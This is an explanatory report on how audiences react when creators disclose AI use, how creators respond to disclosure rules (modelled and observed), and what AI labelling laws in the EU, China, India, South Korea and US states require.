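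Business school researchers Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments between March 2023 and June 2024. A total of 27,491 people took part (Dolan, 2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*). Participants read and rated a short poem or story, in most cases written by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that AI had written it and others that a person had. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average when participants believed AI was involved (Michigan Ross, *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*). At that rate, a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7.

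Raj and colleagues tried many ways of removing the penalty, and none worked reliably. Switching between poetry and prose, or between first and third person, made no consistent difference. In one experiment the penalty seemed smaller for stories about aliens, but a follow-up did not confirm this. Having participants first read an article about AI's emotional abilities made no difference, nor did asking them to judge the text as art rather than for its coherence. Giving the AI a name and a gender increased the penalty in one experiment but had no clear effect in two repeats.

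Researchers also told some participants that a person had written the text using AI as a tool. In one experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories from 2018 to 2022, presumably written without AI. Ratings fell by 0.393 points when participants heard AI had written the story, and by 0.390 when they heard a person had written it with AI. Authors who describe AI as their tool therefore can't count on a milder reaction. But the researchers did not say what the tool had done, and some readers may have imagined that it wrote most of the story. A statement that AI only checked the spelling might lower ratings less.

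Participants who thought AI was involved also found the writing less authentic. In every experiment that measured authenticity, this difference statistically accounted for the lower ratings of appeal, and Raj and colleagues consider it the main cause. That is plausible, but a general dislike of AI writing could have lowered both ratings, since the same people gave them.

### Studies that found a small effect or none

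Most of these experiments compared an AI label with a statement that a person had written the text, but creators who don't disclose AI use usually say nothing about authorship. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) included that option. Its 254 participants each read one of two 200-word stories written by the AI model Claude, credited to a human author, to Claude or to nobody. Average ratings out of 7 were 4.72 with the human author, 4.52 with Claude and 4.37 with no author, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

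This result doesn't contradict the larger series, because stories with the AI label were rated about 4% lower than those with the human label. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about 14% to a rise of about 5%. The low score for unlabelled stories raises the possibility that naming a human author increases ratings, and that declaring AI use lowers them little compared with giving no label.

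The label had a much clearer effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. They typically estimated 148 minutes for the human author and six for Claude. People who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but those who liked AI were not.

Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, found a small penalty for disclosing AI assistance compared with saying nothing. They showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article, with or without a line saying that AI tools had assisted. The line lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. About a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether they had seen it, which may have diluted the effect.

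Cheong and colleagues also varied the author's photo and biography to test whether disclosure penalises some groups more than others. Among human readers, the penalty did not differ significantly by the author's race or gender. Two AI models also rated the article. Without a disclosure, one favoured Black authors and the other favoured women, but disclosing AI help largely removed these advantages. Both models were small and are now out of date, so a publisher that screens manuscripts with AI would need to test its own system.

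The declared amount of AI use also matters. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 990 evaluations from 261 people in Japan. Participants read a text, rated its author, and then were told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of it, from 0% to 100%. AI had actually written all the texts. The higher the stated percentage, the more the author's ratings fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability.

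Ratings of trust, caring and likability fell most for personal letters. Fiction and poetry did better than factual writing on competence. Some participants thought more highly of an author after learning that the AI share was 0%, which Nakano and colleagues compare to the premium people pay for handmade goods. However, everyone answered the same questions before and after the disclosure, so some may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

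Evidence from other arts is also mixed. According to the review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, listeners liked classical excerpts less when researchers labeled them AI-composed, but the label did not consistently lower ratings of electronic music. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes a study of visual art in which people found works less deep and authentic, but more original, the more AI was said to be involved.

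### Help with editing

Many disclosure rules treat editing more leniently than generation, and an early experiment suggested that readers partly do the same. For *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 essays and stories. Some writers worked alone, some had ChatGPT polish their drafts, and others had it write the first draft. Another 786 people then rated the texts, and about half of them were told how each was written.

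Telling raters that ChatGPT had drafted a text lowered their ratings of both essays and stories. Telling them it had only edited the text lowered ratings of stories but did not clearly lower ratings of essays. Raters who were confident in their own writing tended to react more strongly. Disclosure also made raters disagree more about some kinds of text, so a writer who discloses AI help may find it harder to predict how a particular editor or judge will respond.

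Later studies also found a penalty for AI assistance, but they differ on whether it is smaller than the penalty for AI generation. Raj and colleagues found almost no difference between the two penalties. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in a preregistered study of 547 people, found a penalty for both AI-created and AI-assisted messages. Nakano and colleagues' results better fit a milder reaction to light use, perhaps because participants could see which sentences AI had supposedly produced or edited.

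### Being found out

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people to study how disclosing AI use affects trust in the person who discloses it (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed AI use. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a person had reviewed its output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026).

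Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 people, found a similar trade-off. Disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible but preserved the institution's credibility. When the AI use came out afterwards, trust in the source fell substantially.

Creators deciding whether to declare AI use have to weigh a certain, smaller loss from declaring against a larger loss if they stay silent and are exposed. If they lose *c* by declaring and *e* if exposed, and the chance of exposure is *q*, they lose *qe* on average by staying silent. Declaring leads to a smaller average loss only if *q* is greater than *c*/*e*. If exposure does three times as much damage as declaring, the chance of exposure must be above one in three for declaring to be the better choice.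 If exposure would also end a valuable book contract, and so do 100 times as much damage as declaring, a chance above 1% is enough.

That chance may be low for a self-published novelist. None of the novels examined in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* disclosed whether they contained AI text, yet those with a lot of it still sold at commercial scale. But readers do voice suspicions. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers, all nonfiction. Only 4.4% of the reviews suggested that AI had written the book, but 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI did. The most frequently accused book still averaged 4.1 stars overall.

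In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty for disclosing AI use can encourage concealment and punish those who comply. In a University of Arizona essay on their research, *being honest about using ai work makes people trust you less*, they say the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply if an organisation strictly enforces its disclosure rule.

### Whether people pay less

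An AI label can lower readers' rating of a story without lowering what they will pay to finish it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read part of a short story and then say how much money or work they would give to read the rest. AI had written the story in the style of Jason Brown, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025). Participants rated the story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but they spent as long reading it and offered as much for the ending. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. However, the result may not apply to shoppers, who can see an AI label and choose another book before they become curious about how the story ends.

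In one experiment by Raj and colleagues, participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text, and disclosure had no clear effect on whether they did. The experiment also found no clear general drop in the text's appeal, so it provides little evidence about whether people who like a work less will also pay less for it.

On 29 August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose AI use on their project pages. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared funding before and after the change for 35,832 projects. After the rule, the money raised by AI-related projects fell by 39.8% relative to other projects, and their number of backers fell by 23.9%. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

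The figures probably don't measure the effect of disclosure alone. Wang and Liang identified AI-related projects by searching titles and descriptions for keywords such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT", which would also match gadgets that contain AI. About 15% of all projects matched. If the share was the same after the rule, roughly 3,060 matching projects ended in that period, but only 1,185 of them disclosed AI use. The decline could therefore partly reflect falling interest in AI products, which would have hurt these projects even without the rule.

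The wording of a disclosure also seems to matter. Among the Kickstarter projects that disclosed AI use, the negative effect was smaller when the statement was specific and personal, and larger when it was very enthusiastic or when AI had done most of the work. But in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, a detailed disclosure lowered trust and subscriptions, while a one-line disclosure left both about the same as no disclosure. Backers may want details as evidence that the creator can deliver the product, whereas details about a news article may mainly remind readers how much AI was involved.

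### What the experiments leave out

Most participants in these experiments took part online and were paid to read a short text by an author they had never heard of. None of the experiments tested how loyal readers react when they learn that a favourite novelist used AI. Such readers might be more forgiving, or they might feel betrayed.

Many of the texts came from models that are now old, but this matters less than the age of the data, because each experiment used the same text under different labels and even prize-winning human stories were judged less favorably when labelled as AI. Raj and colleagues stopped collecting data in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since then as more people used AI themselves. Nakano and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant, but Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even among frequent users.

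The penalty may also depend on how common labels are. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, in which calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Bookshops and game stores now sell such a mix. If nearly every game carried a label, as Tim Sweeney expects, each label might do less harm.

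Nearly all these studies rely on what people report after reading. The same paper points out that such reports can't show whether a label changes what people experience or what they are willing to say. For example, a participant may enjoy an AI story but hesitate to admit it.

### Bias or a legitimate preference

The penalty is arguably unfair because the work is the same with and without the label. *Where does the bias begin?* treats the reaction to AI art as a bias and looks for ways to reduce it. Li and colleagues found similar drops in scores for specific qualities, including grammar and vocabulary. Learning that ChatGPT helped with a text does not change its grammar, so a lower mark for grammar is a mistake. The penalty also falls on people who disclose their AI use but not on those who lie about it. It may be especially hard on people who use AI because they are writing in a second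 language.

However, people often care how something was made. A buyer may pay more for a hand-knitted jumper than for an identical machine-made one without being mistaken about its quality. Some readers want to know that a person meant what they are reading. Others object to AI because of appropriation and lost jobs, two of the concerns listed in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who see art without labels tend to attribute the works they like to humans. An undeclared AI work can therefore benefit from the false belief that a human made it, and a label that corrects this belief removes only an unearned benefit.

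Each argument is right about a different kind of decision. Buyers are entitled to choose human work for any of these reasons, and a creator has no claim to a sale that depends on the buyer not knowing AI was used. But an editor marking grammar, or a judge asked to assess only the text, should not let the AI label affect the score.

A vague label can be unfair to creators even when buyers have good reasons for their preferences. Categories of use like MyBibliotheca's would make the label fairer, although the news experiment suggests that extra detail might put some readers off.

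## How creators respond to disclosure rules

A creator who uses AI and meets a disclosure rule can declare the use, conceal it or stop using AI. Rule-makers hope for declarations and worry about concealment, but creators who give up a tool they were allowed to use are easy to overlook. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a mathematical model that includes all three responses.

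### The model

Each creator on a platform such as YouTube makes one work and chooses whichever option pays best. The work earns money in proportion to how much its audience values it, and the platform takes a commission. A detector checks works for undeclared AI use.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Value of an AI-made work, if a human-made work is worth 1 | 1 |
| *c* | Cost of making a work without AI | 0.5 |
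| *δ* | Share of that cost that remains if the creator uses AI | 0.4 |
| *r* | The platform's commission | 0.3 |
| *β* | Chance that the detector classifies a work correctly | 0.6 |
| *f* | Share of its value that a work keeps once it carries an AI label | From 0 to 1, depending on the creator's audience |
| *k* | Share of the remaining value that a work keeps if the detector exposes concealment | 0.8 |
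| *p* | Sanction for concealment that the detector exposes | 0 at first |

Wu and colleagues use these values of *k*, *β*, *r* and *c* in their charts. The example adds *v* = 1 and *δ* = 0.4, so AI work is as good as human work and costs 40% as much to make. The creator's payoffs are:

- without AI: 1 − *r* − *c*
- with AI, concealed: (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc*
- with AI, disclosed: (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*

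A creator who conceals AI use keeps the work's full value *v* if the detector misses it. If the detector catches it, the audience marks the work down twice, once for the AI use and once for the concealment, and the creator also faces the sanction. A creator who discloses avoids the sanction and the second markdown but always takes the first.

With the example's values, a creator earns 0.2 without AI, 0.08 + 0.336*f* − 0.42*p* by using AI and concealing it, and 0.7*f* − 0.2 by using AI and disclosing it. Without a sanction, concealing AI use earns more than avoiding AI when *f* is above 0.36, and disclosing it earns more than concealing it when *f* is above 0.77. Creators in the model are spread evenly across the values of *f*, so about 36% avoid AI, 41% conceal it and 23% disclose it.

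No creator gains by concealing AI use once the sanction exceeds about 17% of what a human-made work earns before commission. Above that level, 57% of creators avoid AI and 43% disclose it. About half of those who had concealed their AI use give it up instead of disclosing it.

The table compares these outcomes with those on a platform that has no disclosure rule and labels whatever AI work its detector finds. The last two columns use the same units as the payoffs.

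| Rule | Avoid AI | Use AI without declaring it | Disclose AI | Platform's income | Creators' income after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure rule | 29% | 71% | – | 0.254 | 0.307 |
| Disclosure rule, no sanction | 36% | 41% | 23% | 0.251 | 0.279 |
| Disclosure rule, sanction above 0.17 | 57% | 0% | 43% | 0.272 | 0.264 |

In this example, a rule without a sanction is slightly worse for the platform than no rule. With the sanction, the platform earns 7% more than it would without a rule, while creators earn 14% less.

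### When a rule pays, and for whom

Wu and colleagues conclude that a disclosure rule raises the platform's income only if AI work is moderately valuable and saves a moderate amount of money. With the example's costs, the rule raises income when *v* is between about 0.57 and 1.44. Below that range the rule changes nothing because nobody uses AI, and above it AI work is so good that the platform loses money by labelling it or discouraging creators from using AI.

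The most profitable sanction also changes as AI improves. Once *v* passes 1.3, the platform earns the most with a sanction too small to end all concealment, because a larger one would deter too many creators from making valuable AI work. If AI work improves much further, the most profitable sanction is zero.

The rule always leaves creators as a group worse off, because it lowers the payoff from using AI and raises no other payoff. A creator who avoids AI earns the same as before, while one who uses it is now either sure to be labeled or faces an extra loss if caught.

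That conclusion depends on the assumption that competition from AI doesn't affect human creators' incomes. If AI books displace human authors, as the Authors Guild fears, a disclosure rule could win back some of those authors' sales. The model leaves out both this benefit and the value to readers of knowing what they are buying.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The model's treatment of wrongly flagged creators is especially unrealistic. With *β* = 0.6, the detector wrongly flags 40% of human-made works, but their creators all win their appeals at no cost. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent even though she had 11 drafts and a notebook to support her denial.

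Suppose an appeal costs a creator 0.1, which is half of what a human-made work earns after costs. Four in ten human creators would need to appeal, so the average payoff from avoiding AI would fall from 0.2 to 0.16. Without a sanction, only 24% of creators would then avoid AI, compared with 36% before. Ending concealment would take a sanction of 0.22. An unreliable detector can push people towards AI by making honest human work less rewarding.

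With a better detector, one with *β* above about 0.79, the audience's loss of trust would be enough to end concealment without any sanction. But a platform has to choose its detector carefully, because false-positive rates vary widely.

The model probably also exaggerates how much audiences dislike AI. Because *f* can be anything from 0 to 1, the average label halves a work's value, but in the experiments by Raj and colleagues, ratings fell by only about 6%. If every label reduced a work's value by 6%, everyone in the example would use AI and disclose it, even without a sanction. Creators would benefit from concealing it only if the chance of detection were below about one in four.

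Many real creators do not disclose. They may think detection is unlikely, or fear losses that ratings don't measure, such as a rejected paper or a cancelled book. Some have misunderstood the rule, whereas all creators in the model understand it.

### Ways around a rule

Some creators disclose only what a rule requires. The South African writer Coral Hart has published more than 370 books with AI since February 2025 and mentions this only when a sales platform requires it, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). "For the last 16 years, nobody's asked me what my creative process was," Hart said. Her approach breaks no rule, but readers may never learn that she used AI if the platform keeps her answer private, as Amazon does.

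Before publication, a human proofreader removes any remaining "AI tells" from Hart's books. This may simply be good editing, since readers find those phrases tiresome, but it also makes the AI use harder for readers and detectors to identify. Hart has trained several hundred people in her method.

Researchers also pay to have traces of AI use removed from their papers. Avi Staiman, who owns a company that helps researchers prepare papers in English, reports in The Scholarly Kitchen a surge in requests to "de-AI" texts that authors had written or translated with AI. The authors feared that a detector or an editor would notice, even though most journals would have accepted AI translation declared in a single sentence. Staiman gives no figures and sells services to these authors, so his report is only anecdotal.

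Other authors write a statement that tells readers almost nothing. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) calls this "paper compliance". It examined 80 articles from journals with AI policies and found disclosures in 14. Eight were vague acknowledgments of AI use, five gave more detail, and one documented part of the process. The sample was small and not random. A short statement such as "AI tools were used for language editing" may also be the whole truth rather than an evasion.

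When creators or publishers blame a contractor for AI use, the claim is hard to judge because it may be true. Mia Ballard said an editor she hired had put AI text into *Shy Girl*, and Tor said AI had been used on a cover without its knowledge. Nobody has measured how often such explanations are false. If a disclosure form asks only whether *the author* used AI, an author can truthfully answer "no" even if an editor ran the whole book through a chatbot. Forms should ask whether anyone who worked on the text or images used AI.

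### Whether the threat of detection changes behaviour

Warning people about detection may do little if those who are caught face no consequences. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote short opinion pieces with a chatbot available, and 12 of them read a notice that an AI detector would analyse their submission. Both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's text. The average similarity between their submissions and that text was 0.953 with the warning and 0.978 without it, where 1 means an exact copy.

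Another 251 people compared pairs of texts and chose the one they thought a human had written. They picked the warned writer's text 54% of the time. This might reflect subtle changes that Tabach's measures missed, but with only 41 texts, a few unusual writers could also explain it.

Participants faced no sanction, so the experiment can't show how authors would behave with a contract at risk. Tabach cites two studies of plagiarism that suggest sanctions matter. Among medical students, plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced detection software and penalties. At the University of Botswana, a warning about the software reduced it only from 20.5% to 16.2%. The students and courses differed, so the penalties may not fully explain the gap. Students also know they must not copy text, whereas authors are often unsure which uses of AI they must declare.

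### Why creators stay silent

Researchers who don't disclose their use of AI mainly fear being judged, according to Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers and often asks them whether they disclose. A paper passes through several editors and reviewers, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. Times Higher Education reports that he and Bu also suggest that authors fear stricter scrutiny, biased reviewers and damage to their reputation. But they inferred this from low disclosure rates and did not ask the authors.

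Staiman lists several more ordinary reasons for not disclosing AI use. Authors don't know what to report, or don't realise that a familiar program now uses AI. Some journals want screenshots or complete chat logs, which can take hours to prepare and bring the author no reward. Some authors know that hardly anyone checks. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he reports AI use only for tasks he could not have done himself, which an editor would not know from reading his paper.

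Some creators may also stay silent about their use of AI without feeling that they are hiding anything. Fang and colleagues cite research in which writers were less willing to acknowledge help from AI than from a human collaborator. They suggest that writers give themselves too much credit for the result, or come to see AI as part of the background, like a word processor.

Authors who speak openly about AI can face harassment. Hart says she has received "tens of thousands" of hate messages and several death threats. Her output makes her an unusually prominent target, so a novelist who declares one AI-written scene should not expect the same, though other authors can see how she was treated.

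### Whether disclosure rules discourage legitimate AI use

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) provides the clearest measured evidence that people avoid AI when others can see them using it, though its experiment did not involve creative work. Workers relied less on AI when evaluators could see how much they used it, and their performance suffered. On average, evaluators penalised a worker slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

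Creative markets may differ, because avoiding AI does not necessarily make a novel worse and some buyers value human work for its own sake. But the available figures do not show a large drop in AI use. The share of new Steam games that disclose AI use has doubled in a year, even though the label is public. In He and Bu's study, AI text increased at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. Some individuals may still have given up AI, but too few to reverse the overall trend.

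Disclosure rules probably burden people writing in a second language more heavily, since they have more reason to use AI for polishing or translation. They may have to write a declaration, risk a reviewer's prejudice and, if Staiman's clients are typical, pay someone to remove the signs of AI. Hiring a human editor instead does not reliably protect them, because human editing raised AI scores on some of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested.

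Disclosure rules also burden authors who use no AI. They may feel obliged to keep old drafts, as The Bookseller reports O'Connor Mertens did, or to avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot. The evidence for this is anecdotal, and many writers would keep their drafts anyway. Changing style for fear of detectors is especially futile when a publisher does not say which detector it uses.

### Possible remedies

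Private disclosure removes most of the reason for concealment. If the platform in the example kept declarations from the audience, every creator would earn the most by using AI and declaring it, with a payoff of 0.5 compared with 0.2 for avoiding AI. Some would still avoid AI because they prefer to do the work themselves. The drawback is that readers would not learn which works used AI.

Private disclosure helps only if the people whose judgement the creator fears cannot see the declaration. For researchers, these are often the editors and reviewers, who are usually the first to see it. A journal could withhold declarations about AI language help from them until they have decided on the paper, then print the statement with the article. It could not withhold declarations about AI used in the analysis, because reviewers need them to judge the results. Staiman suggests a simpler step, which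 is for publishers to say clearly whether AI use will affect the review.

Another approach is to make declarations routine. If every author has to complete a statement, even if only to write "none", a statement no longer singles anyone out. Audiences might also become more tolerant as they see more declarations. Suppose that in the example no label reduced a work's value by more than half. With a sanction large enough to end concealment, only 14% of creators would avoid AI, compared with 57% before. But without a sanction, 54% would conceal their AI use, because many creators who had previously avoided AI would now use it secretly.

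It is uncertain whether routine declarations would make audiences more tolerant. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust even when it was mandatory. Fang and colleagues suggest a gentler approach, in which writers who are about to publish without a declaration see a message that disclosing AI use is a good way to show honesty. They have not tested it. The message might remind writers who forgot to disclose, but it would do little to persuade those who expect to lose a contract if they do.

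An amnesty would let creators correct a declaration without penalty. This could help an author who misread the form, or who learns after signing a contract that an editor used a chatbot. At present, such an author may be safer leaving the declaration uncorrected.

An amnesty should end as soon as the publisher or platform asks about a particular work. If creators could still use it after a detector had flagged their work, they would have no sanction to fear, and 41% in the original example would conceal their AI use. A publisher could remind authors of the amnesty when they deliver the manuscript and again before the book goes to print, while it is still easy to rewrite a passage or amend the contract.

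## What AI labelling laws require, and of whom

Publishers and platforms can make rules only for the people they deal with, whereas several labelling laws also bind AI companies. The EU's AI Act binds both AI companies and the people who publish AI output, but it doesn't require a label on most novels, even if they are written entirely by AI.

### Marking and labelling under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It requires deployers, who use the systems, to label deepfakes and AI text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

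People must be able to notice the label without special software by the time they first see or hear the content, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark.

People who use AI privately are not deployers. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, even someone who posts a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity is outside the Act, unless they regularly earn money from the activity. A self-published author with steady royalties is therefore probably a deployer, while someone who posts fan fiction for fun is not. The same rules apply to authors who live outside the EU if they intend their work to reach readers there.

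The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a company is the deployer when a freelancer uses AI on its behalf and under its control, but not when it merely commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. By the same reasoning, an illustrator who secretly used an image generator for a book cover would be responsible for any label the law required, and the publisher would not.

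Shops and platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers either. The Act therefore does not require Amazon to ask authors about their use of AI or to label their books. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks and labels that others add.

### Deepfakes and the lighter duty for art

The Commission says a deepfake can show people or things that could plausibly exist, as well as real ones. A photorealistic portrait of an invented woman can therefore be a deepfake, but a picture of a dragon cannot.

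Such a portrait on the cover of a crime novel needs a label if viewers would take it for a genuine photograph. The Commission tells deployers to consider what the audience expects, and says photorealism alone does not decide the matter. Readers know that cover art is often staged or painted, so many realistic covers may fall outside the definition.

Deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works still need a disclosure, but it must not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. For example, a film with a digitally de-aged actor can carry the notice in its credits. This lighter duty applies only if the work's artistic character is obvious to the audience. If a work both informs and entertains, the Commission applies the ordinary duty, so documentary makers cannot rely on the lighter one.

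The Commission's examples affect music and games too:

- AI music that resembles the individual style of existing artists appears among the artistic deepfakes, so a professional musician who releases such a song should disclose it.
- Game imagery that simulates real people also gets the lighter duty, while invented forests and castles are not deepfakes at all.
- AI voices for fictional characters in audiobooks and games need no deepfake label if nobody is deceived about who is narrating.

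### Text under human review, and why novels escape

Matters of public interest include politics, health and the environment, and a text can inform the public by giving opinions as well as facts.

Under the guidelines, the exception for text with human review and editorial responsibility applies only if the reviewer has relevant knowledge and examines the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling does not count, and neither does a review by another AI system. Whoever is responsible should be publicly identifiable and provide contact details, for example on a book's copyright page. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review.

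One of the Commission's examples of text that needs a label is an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed. But the guidelines do not seem to prevent authors from reviewing their own books. A doctor who has a chatbot draft a book about vaccination, checks every claim and takes public responsibility for it could probably omit the label. Someone with no medical knowledge who only tidied the chatbot's prose would still have to label the book.

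The Commission lists academic peer review as an example of human review. A peer-reviewed paper on public health would therefore usually need no label under EU law, however much of it a chatbot wrote, as long as someone holds editorial responsibility. The journal may still require the author to declare the AI use.

An ordinary novel falls outside the labelling duty because it does not aim to inform the public. The Commission lists "AI-generated fantasy novels" as outside the duty. A realistic novel that argues for a climate policy is a less clear case, since opinions count as information, but an authority probably would not treat a story as a public information text. Even if the duty applied, a novel from a publishing house may qualify for the exception for reviewed text.

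The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics. An author who advertises a machine-written novel as entirely human work might break that rule, even though the AI Act does not require the author to disclose that AI wrote it.

### Dates and fines

The grace period for marking by older AI systems ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Deployers had no grace period, so their duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

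The Commission treats older text and older images differently. If a chatbot wrote a public-interest text in June and the author published it in September, the text needs a label unless it qualifies for the review exception. A deepfake illustration generated in June does not need one, even if it appears in the same book.

The maximum fine for breaking either duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, it is whichever is lower. If a self-employed author with a turnover of €40,000 counts as a small business, their maximum fine would be €1,200. Authorities must also consider whether the failure was deliberate and how serious it was.

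### The Code of Practice and its icons

Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code from June, which the Commission later judged adequate. Those that do not sign it have the same legal duties but must find another way to show that they comply, and can expect more questions from the authorities.

The first half of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) covers how providers should mark content. Providers generally mark images, audio, video and formatted documents with both digitally signed metadata, which records that AI generated or altered the content, and an invisible watermark in the content itself. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and very short passages don't need one. Providers must also offer a tool, usually free of charge, that detects their marks.

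The second half covers labels. Deployers may use one of three free EU icons or design an equivalent that shows the letters "AI". One icon adds the word "generated" for content made entirely by AI, and another adds "modified" for content partly changed by AI. The third is plain, and deployers can add their own explanation to it. In user tests, people found icons with an explicit word clearer than those without one.

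The label for a text can go near the headline or in the details at the front. For art, it can go somewhere less intrusive, such as the packaging, an exhibition leaflet or a cinema ticket. An audio deepfake normally starts with a short spoken notice.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the half on marking and 219 the half on labels; some had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the half on marking. Amazon, xAI, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno were not on the list. The largest book publishers were not on it either, perhaps because the labelling duty affects few of their books.

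### Enforcement so far

Authorities have been able to enforce Article 50 since August, but none appears to have announced a fine for breaking it as of early December. National authorities are responsible for most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises only some systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those built into very large platforms or search engines.

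Many countries were slow to prepare. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, 高 reports. Denmark still had no national supervisor when the duties began, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Poland's new AI office started work on 28 October and can inspect and fine companies, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The same article reports that common technical standards for marking are still unfinished. The Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

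Regulators can act on deepfakes under older laws, as Italy's data protection authority did in a case against a company in the Mediaset group. The company had broadcast deepfakes on the programme *Striscia la Notizia*, and argued that the duty to disclose them would apply only from August 2026. The authority did not need to decide that question, PPC Land reports, because it found the broadcasts unlawful under data protection law. It banned further use of the complainant's data in this way but imposed no fine.

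### Labelling laws elsewhere

China's law comes closest to a general self-disclosure requirement. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. AI services must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible one on the content. People who publish AI-generated content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function.

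Chinese platforms must then check content for signs of AI generation. If a platform finds a hidden label, it tells the audience that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the user has declared AI use, it says that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The audience can therefore see roughly how strong the evidence is, which few Western labels show. The measures do not exempt fiction, so on a plain reading they cover a novelist who posts AI-written chapters online.

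India has a similar system for a narrower range of content. Its amended Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, apply to realistic synthetic images, audio and video, but not to text alone. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label synthetic content. A platform that knowingly lets violations pass can lose its protection from liability for what users post. This risk gives platforms a strong reason to check declarations, but may also lead them to label genuine videos as synthetic to be safe.

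South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer AI products and services to tell users that a product relies on generative AI and to indicate that its output is AI-generated. Realistic deepfakes must carry a clear notice, which can take a lighter form for art, much as in the EU. According to government guidance, a film-maker who only uses an AI tool is a user and has no such duty. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

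California's AI Transparency Act also focuses on AI companies. It covers providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and under a 2025 amendment their duties begin on 2 August 2026. Providers must put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems create, give users the option of a visible disclosure, and offer a free detection tool. The Act does not cover text. From 2027, the amendment also requires large social networks, search engines and similar platforms to show users any standard provenance data they find. This requirement would not apply to an ordinary online bookshop.

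New York's law on synthetic performers applies only to advertising. Since 9 June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose this. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as a particular real one. Trailers for films and games are exempt if they use the performer in the same way as the work itself. The exemption covers audiovisual works, so a novelist who promotes a book with a video of an AI-generated actor probably has to disclose that the actor is synthetic.

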